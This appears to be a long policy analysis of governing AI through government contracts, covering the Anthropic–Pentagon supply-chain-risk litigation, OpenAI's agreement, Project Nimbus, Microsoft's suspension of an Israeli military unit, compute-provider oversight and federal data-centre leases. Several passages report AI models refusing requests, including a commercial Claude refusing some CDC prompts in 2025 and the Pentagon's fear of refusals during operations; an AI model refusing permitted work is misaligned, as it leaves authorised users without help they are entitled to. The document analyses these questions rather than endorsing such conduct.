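Flow-down clauses can reach some developers that have no federal contract, because a company that sells an AI service to an agency may use another developer's model. They cannot reach a developer that sells only to consumers or releases its model for anyone to download. If agencies tried to impose the tests on every model that a contractor's staff use internally, a developer could cite *Liberty Mutual* and argue that the link to federal purchasing was too remote. GSA's final clause avoids that argument by excluding contractors'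 internal tools.

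## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a dispute over who sets the limits of use

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for every lawful purpose, insisting on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could have ended the relationship, and Anthropic had offered to help it move to another supplier, but the Pentagon instead declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own work, but cannot bar its contractors from all business with Anthropic.

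### Two exceptions to an agreement

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year other transaction agreement for prototype work, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into more of the department's activities.

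Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial policy. The military policy allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at first. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

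In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept the two exceptions. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier, in a memo telling officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all contracts for AI services within 180 days. *When the Court Said Orwellian the Pentagon Anthropic Ruling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the memo as also calling for models "free from usage policy constraints".

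Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each exception. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he objected that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law would not resolve that objection, since a new kind of surveillance might be legal only because Congress had not foreseen it.

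### Ten days in February and March

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that the military could not do without it.

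Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The following afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

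These orders went far beyond military uses of Claude. The judge's first decision in the case, *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, gives two examples. The National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company that used Claude for its customer service chatbot could not have been a defence contractor.

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent the company new contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here". A day later the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

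### Why the case went to two courts

The Pentagon used two statutes. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that foreign enemies might attack military systems through the global technology supply chain. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The secretary must also find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered.

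The second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It gives agencies a similar power, but its definition covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, not just an adversary.

Under the 2018 Act, a company has 60 days after receiving notice to ask the D.C. Circuit to review its exclusion (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that section, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, in a federal trial court in San Francisco. It filed this case and the one in the D.C. Circuit on 9 March.

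### Judge Lin's judgment for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March and gave final judgment on 27 August. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, acted without first giving the company a fair chance to respond, and exceeded its powers under § 3252.

Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and refused to sign a contract without them. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's hostility made it more likely to commit sabotage, but Lin found nothing to support this. She wrote that asking difficult questions or insisting on particular terms does not make a supplier a potential adversary.

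The Pentagon's case also depended on a mistake about the technology. Its only analysis was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. But a deployed Claude Gov model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read the military's prompts. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use. The government stopped defending that claim and argued instead that a future model might contain hidden flaws. Lin answered that many software suppliers could in theory supply software with hidden flaws.

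The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. In its notices to Congress, the Pentagon said that less intrusive measures were unavailable but discussed none.

On the First Amendment claim, Lin relied partly on the memo, which said that the risk had grown because Anthropic was dealing with the Pentagon in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government asked her to use the more lenient test for contractors' speech, from cases such as the Kansas rubbish collector's. She held that this test covers decisions such as ending or refusing a contract, whereas Trump and Hegseth had also tried to cut Anthropic off from other companies, which a customer has no power to do.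 She added that the government would lose even under the lenient test.

The government reasonably replied that it acted because Anthropic refused the contract terms, and would have done the same had the company refused silently. Lin answered that the Pentagon now said it distrusted Anthropic whatever the contract allowed, so accepting the terms would not have protected the company. This is one of the weaker steps in her reasoning, because Hegseth had offered that way out in his ultimatum. Her other evidence is stronger. The Pentagon had worked under the same limits for two years without recording a supply-chain concern, and it was still negotiating a contract on the day Anthropic received the designation.

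Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers. Lin also said the Pentagon could choose another supplier and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision for the Pentagon

The appeals court had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court thought a financial loss to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

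On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, focused on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had meant something like sabotage, but Katsas read the word more broadly, as arranging, operating or controlling something. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works because it deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas called this a "certainty" as well as a risk, as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports.

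The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the statute depends on what a supplier does, not why. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems created a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

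This description and Lin's finding that the limits on military use were purely contractual can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Anthropic cannot enforce its usage policy once a Claude Gov model is running on military systems, but it trains the model beforehand, and training can lead a model to refuse requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. Those refusals were accidental, and that version was not built for government work, but they show why a military buyer might worry about refusals even if it trusts the supplier's motives.

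Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as the kind of risk that justifies a blacklist (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The majority has a fair argument from the text, since Congress chose "any person" in 2018 after using "adversary" in 2010. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, and judges often read a general phrase in light of the specific words before it. The majority's reading is also so broad that almost any major AI developer could meet the definition, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security, but courts tend to defer to such findings.

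Katsas said that his ruling could stand alongside Lin's because the two statutes use different definitions. That reconciles the statutory rulings, but the courts disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found retaliation and an unfair process, and the D.C. Circuit rejected both claims. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority treated the Pentagon's procedural failures as harmless because a chance to respond would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Lin had refused to assume that a response would have made no difference. Part of the disagreement may be because the courts reviewed different measures, since only Lin ruled on the president's order and the ban on all commercial dealings.

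### What remains in force

The § 4713 designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. It does not cover the rest of the federal government. Lin's judgment blocks the § 3252 designation, stops agencies from carrying out Trump's order and sets aside Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. The government had conceded that no statute allowed that ban.

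| Measure | Ruling | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Unlawful retaliation (Lin) | Agencies may not carry it out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | No statutory basis (Lin) | Blocked |
| § 3252 designation | Unlawful (Lin) | Blocked |
| § 4713 designation | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, 2–1) | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Even the § 3252 designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, and could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for a military system. But Hegseth did not withdraw his announcement, so a cautious contractor had good reason to drop Claude altogether.

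On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, preferably with all its judges taking part, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

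The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction. At both sides' request, the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### OpenAI's different bargain

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted that the military could use its models for all lawful purposes. The agreement refers to existing law on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI relies on technical safeguards it operates itself. Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published.

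Amodei objects to surveillance that existing law permits, so a reference to that law does not answer his objection. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of this criticism, since it announced extra surveillance terms within days.

The safeguards may give OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had. Anthropic could write a prohibition into a contract but could not see whether the military obeyed it. A company that runs its own filters can block a request when someone makes it. But filters work on individual requests, and surveillance may consist of many requests that each look harmless. The Pentagon can also demand changes to the safeguards when the agreement comes up for renewal.

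Michael's fear that a supplier could interfere during an operation applies at least as much to a company that operates its own safeguards as to one that cannot alter its model after deployment. On Katsas's broad reading of "manipulate", OpenAI's safeguards might count as manipulation too. OpenAI's best defence would be that the Pentagon had agreed to its safeguards, whereas it had asked Anthropic to remove its limits.

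### Remedies that arrive after the use

Tillipman argues that a supplier cannot rely on a contract to prevent a use it objects to, because the contract's remedies come too late. If the Pentagon used a model for surveillance that the contract prohibited, neither a later payment nor ending the contract could undo the surveillance.

The supplier must also find out how its product is used, and Anthropic could do so only by asking because it could not see the military's prompts. In January 2026 one of its executives asked a software vendor about Claude's role in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic did not try to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The question still alarmed defence officials, and Michael cited it as a reason for distrust.

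The same delay would hurt the Pentagon if a model refused an authorised request during a battle. The Pentagon might win compensation later, but that would not help the soldiers who had needed the model. Both sides therefore wanted a guarantee in advance. Anthropic wanted certain uses prohibited, and the Pentagon wanted a promise that it could use the model for any lawful purpose.

### Who should decide

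The Pentagon holds that decisions about military force belong to elected leaders and the officers under them. Congress and the courts set the limits, and voters can remove a president who exceeds them, but nobody outside Anthropic can remove its chief executive for deciding that a lawful operation should not go ahead. The military also buys from many companies, and planning an operation would be difficult if each had its own list of forbidden uses.

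There would also be disputes about borderline cases. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. In a fast-moving attack, the call could take too long. Anthropic said publicly that it had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner", and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

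Michael also argued, in an interview on 20 November, that Anthropic's terms prevented weapons development and battlefield management, and that weapons developers are the military's supply chain (Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). If Claude cannot do what those companies need, the Pentagon has a reason to keep it out of their military work. But his description of the terms is doubtful, because RedState's account of the September ruling lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had allowed.

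Anthropic holds that a buyer may decline a product but may not punish its maker. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and could buy from someone else. It claimed only the right to decide what it sells, and argued that it understood better than its customer where Claude was likely to fail. If the government can respond to a refusal by harming the supplier's other business, the supplier can no longer negotiate freely. Other companies may also stop warning customers about the limits of their products.

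These positions conflict less than the public argument suggested. The first position is a good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy a different model, but it does not justify an order about a civilian agency's website. The hard question is what the Pentagon may do about contractors. If it only stopped buying Claude directly, Claude would remain in products that other companies sell to the military. Excluding Claude only from military work would solve that problem and is close to an ordinary purchasing decision.

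It is less clear whether the Pentagon needed a supply-chain designation to do this. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, noted that the Pentagon bypassed its ordinary procurement channels. Lin pointed out that the usual regulations have ways to deal with subcontractors, and the record contained no explanation of why they were inadequate.

### Leverage beyond the contract

If the Pentagon had only ended the July 2025 agreement, Anthropic would have lost at most $100 million a year in revenue on average, and less in profit. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times as large. In terms of the leverage test, the government increased *L*, the supplier's loss if it kept refusing, without offering it any more business.

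Anthropic still refused. One reason may be that *c*, the loss from giving in, was also large. The company told the court that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded, and it might also have lost staff and customers. The other is that the government might not have been able to carry out the threat.

Suppose a company thinks giving in would cost it $500 million and a blacklist would cost it $2 billion. If the blacklist is certain, the company gives in. If it expects the courts to strike the blacklist down, and so puts the chance of the full loss below 25 per cent, it does better to refuse and sue. Judicial review therefore affects bargaining even before a judge rules. Lin's injunction came within a month and limited the damage, but the D.C. Circuit's decision makes similar threats more believable in future, at least for work connected to the military.

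The blacklist also hurt the government and its suppliers. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had lost contracts and might have to rebuild products that contained work done with Claude. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and civilian and intelligence agencies wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model. A government's threat to stop using a product at once is weaker when it depends on that product, and the government conceded this by allowing a six-month phase-out.

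Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts. It says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*), but it went public on 19 November valued at almost $2 trillion. A small developer that relied on defence contractors for most of its sales could go bankrupt before a court ruled, so it would probably accept the Pentagon's terms.

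A company that has not yet sold to the military must now weigh the profit from a contract against the chance that a disagreement will endanger its other business, and it can choose to stay out of the market. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted it about the government's measures, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. If enough developers stay away for this reason, the Pentagon will have fewer suppliers to choose from, although it will have more power over those that remain.

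## Governing AI compute through cloud contracts and data-centre leases

Many AI developers rent the chips they use, so a government could try to govern AI through the companies that rent them out. Cloud companies will accept strict terms from a government customer, as Google and Amazon did in Israel, but those terms protect the government's own use of the cloud and do not regulate other customers' AI work. A government would find it much harder to get a contract that binds all of a provider's customers, because they can move to another provider or buy their own chips. The conditions in a lease of public land can cover everyone who uses the data centre on it. In January 2025 the United States planned to put security and model-testing conditions in such leases, but it dropped the plan six months later.

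### What Israel obtained from Google and Amazon

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. Many of its terms stayed secret until October 2025, when +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported on leaked finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to *No restrictions and a secret wink*, The Wire's republication of the +972 article, the two companies may not restrict Israel's use of their services, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or the companies later change their policies. A company that restricted Israel's use would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties.

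According to a finance ministry analysis, this allowed the government to use any service as long as it did not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Officials wanted this protection because they feared that a foreign court, or pressure from employees and shareholders, might lead a company to cut Israel off.

The other unusual term in the reported contract requires the company to signal to Israel when it hands Israel's data to a foreign country. American authorities can order a US cloud company to hand over data it stores abroad, and a court may forbid the company to tell the customer. The company must still signal the request by paying the Israeli government a sum based on the requesting country's dialling code, within 24 hours of handing over the data. The payment is 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). Canada also uses +1, so the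 payment does not distinguish it from the United States. If the company concludes that the court's order forbids even this signal, it pays 100,000 shekels (about $30,000), so Israel learns that some country has the data but not which one.

Former American prosecutors told The Guardian that such payments could break a secrecy order, though other experts thought they might comply with the letter of the law. Israeli officials had noted that a company might have to choose between violating the contract and violating its legal obligations. A contract cannot release a company from a court order, so Israel would get its warning only if the company was willing to risk punishment at home.

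Google said it was "false" to imply that it had been involved in illegal activity, and Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Neither company answered when asked whether it had used the code. Israel's finance ministry called the suggestion that it makes companies break the law baseless, but confirmed that both companies have "stringent contractual obligations" to protect Israel's interests. None of the three directly denied that the contract contains the clause.

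Google has said repeatedly that the ministries using Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel, agree to its terms of service. But The Intercept reported in *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) that a government overview of the contract describes "Adjusted Terms of Service" as the only terms that apply. Israel's finance ministry refuses to publish the adjusted terms. Google's statement could be literally true if the ministries accepted terms that Israel had already rewritten.

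Before Google won the Project Nimbus contract, an internal report warned that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). A consultancy hired by Google advised it to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military. A later internal report noted that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years and that Google would have little ability to leave.

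Google accepted because the deal was worth far more to it than its share of the $1.2 billion. It estimated that an Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, partly from banks and private companies. Israel also had several bidders and told them the terms were not negotiable. The two winners reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept those terms.

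Nimbus is therefore good evidence that a government can stop a cloud company from enforcing its own rules against that government. It is much weaker evidence that a government could make the company enforce rules against others, because the reported terms don't cover which other customers Google or Amazon must serve or what those customers may do with AI.

### Why Microsoft could cut off a military unit

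Microsoft served Israel's defence ministry under separate contracts. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibited such use and that the law firm Covington & Burling would investigate.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Investigators had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's story, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. They worked from Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages and did not open the ministry's files. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources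 knew things Microsoft could not find out without breaking its privacy promises.

The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reports that the investigation never established what the files contained. Microsoft could act anyway because it was enforcing its own terms and did not have to prove a case in court first. It did give the ministry a chance to show that its use was allowed.

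| | Nimbus, as reported | Microsoft's contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | Terms that Israel adjusted | Microsoft's standard terms |
| Power to suspend service | Prohibited, with penalties | Microsoft used it when it found evidence of a breach |
| What the supplier can see | Very little | Its own business records, but not the customer's files |
| Location of the servers | Data centres in Israel | Partly in Europe |

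The location also gave Microsoft a reason to act. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, the company feared that some military units' use of its cloud exposed it to legal risks in Europe. The Nimbus contract puts disputes under Israeli jurisdiction, and its data centres are in Israel, so a company that broke the contract would have valuable property within reach of Israeli courts.

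The suspension was narrow, and Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that the company still sells software, cloud services and AI services such as translation to the ministry. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) reports that Microsoft ended the inquiry in June 2026 and promised better checks before signing national security contracts.

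It is also doubtful that the suspension stopped the surveillance. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Israel planned to move the data to Amazon. By May 2026 some Israeli defence work had moved to Amazon and Google, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*, but it is unclear whether this included the recordings. EFF, which has campaigned against Nimbus, said in April 2026 that it had seen no meaningful action by either company. Microsoft could decide what ran on its own cloud, but its customer did not have to change what it was doing because two other providers were willing to take its work.

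### Compute providers as regulators

Both Israeli cases were disputes about a government's own use of the cloud. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers help governments supervise private AI developers. Providers would secure AI models, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what those customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

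The proposal would apply to few customers because it covers only frontier AI, which needs a very large number of chips. It was intended as regulation, but it also suggests that providers could add AI safety rules to their own terms of service. A government that buys cloud services could ask for such rules as a condition of its business.

**Securing models.** A contract could require the provider to protect customers' model weights to a stated standard and report any break-in. FedRAMP already does part of this for federal cloud services. This is the easiest of the four jobs to get done by contract, because a provider's guards, access controls and firewalls protect many customers at once, and the government already needs them for its own data. Heim and colleagues thought existing protection, along with good practice by customers, would stop most opportunistic thieves but not hackers working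 for a state. They suggested the law might set a higher standard, as it does for health and defence data, because the theft of a dangerous model could harm people who have no contract with the provider.

A contract could require the provider to keep records of customers' identities and chip use for a fixed period and produce them after an accident. Providers already have most of this information for billing, including a customer's name, address and payment details, which chips it rented and for how long. Heim and colleagues still wanted legislation requiring providers to keep relevant records, with limits to protect privacy. A contract does not override a privacy law that forbids the provider to disclose the records.

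A contract could require a cloud provider to check who a large customer is, and to compare the customer's description of its work with how it uses the chips. Heim and colleagues recommended checking identity as thoroughly as banks check risky clients, including finding out who ultimately owns the company, because a customer can fake much of the ordinary billing information.

To estimate the amount of computation, the provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed the customer actually uses and the time. Suppose a customer rents 40,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and uses 34 per cent of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

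40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁶ calculations

That is just above 10²⁶, the level at which President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report a training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for the same time and at the same rate of use. Their figure looks high, since the H100's peak speed is close to the one in this example, but only a few customers rent as many chips as either estimate requires.

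A customer could avoid the threshold by using three providers for 30 days each, since each provider would count only about 3.5 × 10²⁵ calculations. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted providers to monitor the rate of computation as well as the total, because 40,000 chips running together look suspicious even after a month. Matching the three parts would still require the providers to share information, and a contract with one provider cannot oblige the other two to do so.

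The provider must also tell training apart from other work. In one set of experiments, software that saw only how the chips behaved identified the type of AI model correctly 95 per cent of the time. Heim and colleagues warned that this might be too unreliable for real use. If a provider checked 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 were reportable training runs, and the software misclassified 5 per cent of each kind, it would catch nine or ten of the reportable runs but wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. The provider could ask those customers to explain their work before telling the government, though some would resent the questions.

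Cloud providers cannot normally check anything that depends on the customer's code or data, such as whether a developer ran a safety test. Some newer chips have a protected area that can certify one fact about a computing job without revealing the rest. As of 2024, nobody had fully proved this method in commercial use.

Microsoft's inquiry a year later was an unplanned test of these ideas, and the results fit them quite well. Microsoft could tell from business records that the ministry was using a lot of storage in the Netherlands, but not what it was storing. Providers could likewise use the records they keep to check a rule about the size of a training run, but to check a rule about its purpose they would often have to rely on the customer's honesty or an outside source.

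A contract could require the provider to refuse a large cluster of chips to any customer that had not notified the government of its training run, or to suspend a customer that lied. Providers can easily close an account, as Microsoft showed, but blocking a single model is harder because they would have to see what the customer is running.

Heim and colleagues thought new legislation was most necessary for cutting off a developer's access to compute. The proposed American rules would have let the government restrict service only to foreign customers or countries linked to malicious cyber activity. They would not have let it order a provider to stop a domestic developer's training run. Heim and colleagues wanted any such power to come with clear rules on when a developer could lose access and a way to appeal. A contract could give the provider a right to suspend service, but the developer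 would have only the remedies in that contract, which the provider's lawyers wrote.

Nimbus shows that a customer with enough bargaining power can have terms of service removed before it signs, which is a weakness in using them to govern AI compute. If large AI developers could do the same, the rules would apply mainly to smaller customers, who are less likely to train the most dangerous models.

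### Customer-identity checks

The US government had begun to write one of these duties into law. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American compute providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those that train very large models. The proposal relied on emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, so it would not have covered American developers.

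Heim and colleagues wanted similar checks on domestic customers, but only on those using enough compute to train frontier models. They thought this would be less intrusive than checking every foreign customer, which critics had called a threat to privacy and to the competitiveness of American cloud companies. They also suggested that providers report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so the government would not receive everyone's records.

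In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, including its instruction to require reports of foreign training runs. A government could still ask for identity checks in its cloud contracts. This is realistic because providers have their own reasons to know who their biggest customers are, and honest developers lose little by proving their identity.

Some cloud providers have a conflict of interest because they also develop AI or own stakes in companies that do. Google trains its own models, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI. Such a provider might overlook a late report from its partner, because both make money if the model comes out sooner. Heim and colleagues recommended extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for providers. A contract could give the government a right to audit, but the threat of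 losing a licence would be stronger, because the provider would lose all its customers and not just the government.

### Leases of federal land

A landlord can set conditions for everything that happens in a building, including work by the tenant's customers. Executive Order 14141, which Biden signed on 14 January 2025, would have used this power for AI. It told the Pentagon and the Energy Department each to look for at least three sites where private companies could build data centres for frontier AI. The companies would compete for leases, pay for construction and supply enough clean power to match their data centres' needs.

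The leases would also have required tenants to follow standards for cybersecurity, supply chains and physical protection, which covered model weights as well as the buildings and chips. Operators would have had to agree to work with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, to evaluate the models on the site for national security risks. The order gave the government a chance to learn what a model could do, but it did not set a score that a model had to reach or give the government a general veto over a model's release.

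Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before any company had signed a lease under it. The replacement, Executive Order 14318, aimed to speed up permits for large data centres and told agencies to make federal land available, but it did not repeat the model-evaluation condition. The next day the Energy Department named four sites for AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

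The department's later invitations to developers for these sites dealt largely with money and electricity. A developer had to pay to build, run and eventually dismantle its project, and had to arrange its own grid connection. These terms protect taxpayers, but they do not help the government find out which models the tenant's customers train. The department could still negotiate security or testing conditions for a particular site, since the July order did not forbid them.

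The 2025 conditions were easy to abolish because no tenant had signed them. A signed lease would have stopped a tenant from dropping them on its own, but a later administration could still have agreed to delete them, as NTIA did with the freeze on .com prices.

The condition must also pass through several companies. Suppose the Energy Department leases land to a property company, which builds a data centre and rents it to a cloud company, which rents the chips to an AI developer. Officials would need the developer's permission to test the model, but the government's only contract is with the property company. The lease would need a flow-down clause that reached the developer. Without one, the government could threaten to evict the property company over a test it could not arrange.

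Eviction is also a drastic penalty for a late safety test. Lenders who finance a data centre usually insist on time to fix a breach before the landlord can end the lease, and the government may want the site to keep running. Smaller penalties, such as a daily charge or a right to stop the tenant from adding more chips, would be more believable.

A landlord can ask for more when the site is worth more to the tenant. If a federal site would let a company open six months earlier than a private site, and the company values this advantage at $400 million, it would accept security and testing conditions that cost $100 million. If the advantage were worth only $50 million because private sites could open almost as quickly, the company would build on private land. The July order may therefore have reduced the government's leverage as a landlord by making permits faster for large data centres in general.

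### A rule for all of a provider's customers

A government without suitable land might try to use its position as a customer instead. Suppose a compute provider rents out 100,000 AI chips and makes a profit of $1 billion a year. The government rents 5,000 of the chips, which bring in $50 million of that profit. When its contract comes up for renewal, it asks the provider to require any customer that wants more than 10,000 chips to prove its identity, declare what the chips are for and notify the government before a large training run.

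Two AI developers rent that many chips, and together they bring the provider $300 million in profit a year. The checks would cost $5 million a year to run. If the provider sees a 20 per cent chance that both developers would leave because of the rule, its expected loss is $60 million, and the total cost of the rule (*c* in the leverage test) is $65 million. Losing the government as a customer would cost it $50 million (*L*), so it refuses.

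| $ million a year | *c* | *L* | Provider's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent chance that the developers leave | 65 | 50 | Refuse |
| 10 per cent chance that they leave | 35 | 50 | Accept |
| 20 per cent chance, but the government pays $20 million more | 65 | 70 | Accept |
| Chip shortage | At least 5 | 2 | Refuse |

In a chip shortage, other customers would quickly take any capacity that came free, so the provider would lose little if either the developers or the government left. If losing the government's business would cost it only $2 million, it would refuse to spend $5 million on the checks. The government has the least influence as a customer when demand for compute is highest, which is probably also when developers are training the most models.

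If the provider accepts, it is bound only by the terms it agreed to. If it accepts the identity checks but not the advance notices, the government has no right to the notices. The provider also has to put the rule into its own contracts with developers. If a developer has reserved chips for two more years on terms that do not allow the change, the provider must wait for the reservation to end or pay for the developer's consent. An ordinary flow-down clause would not bind the developers, because they are not subcontractors on the government's contract.

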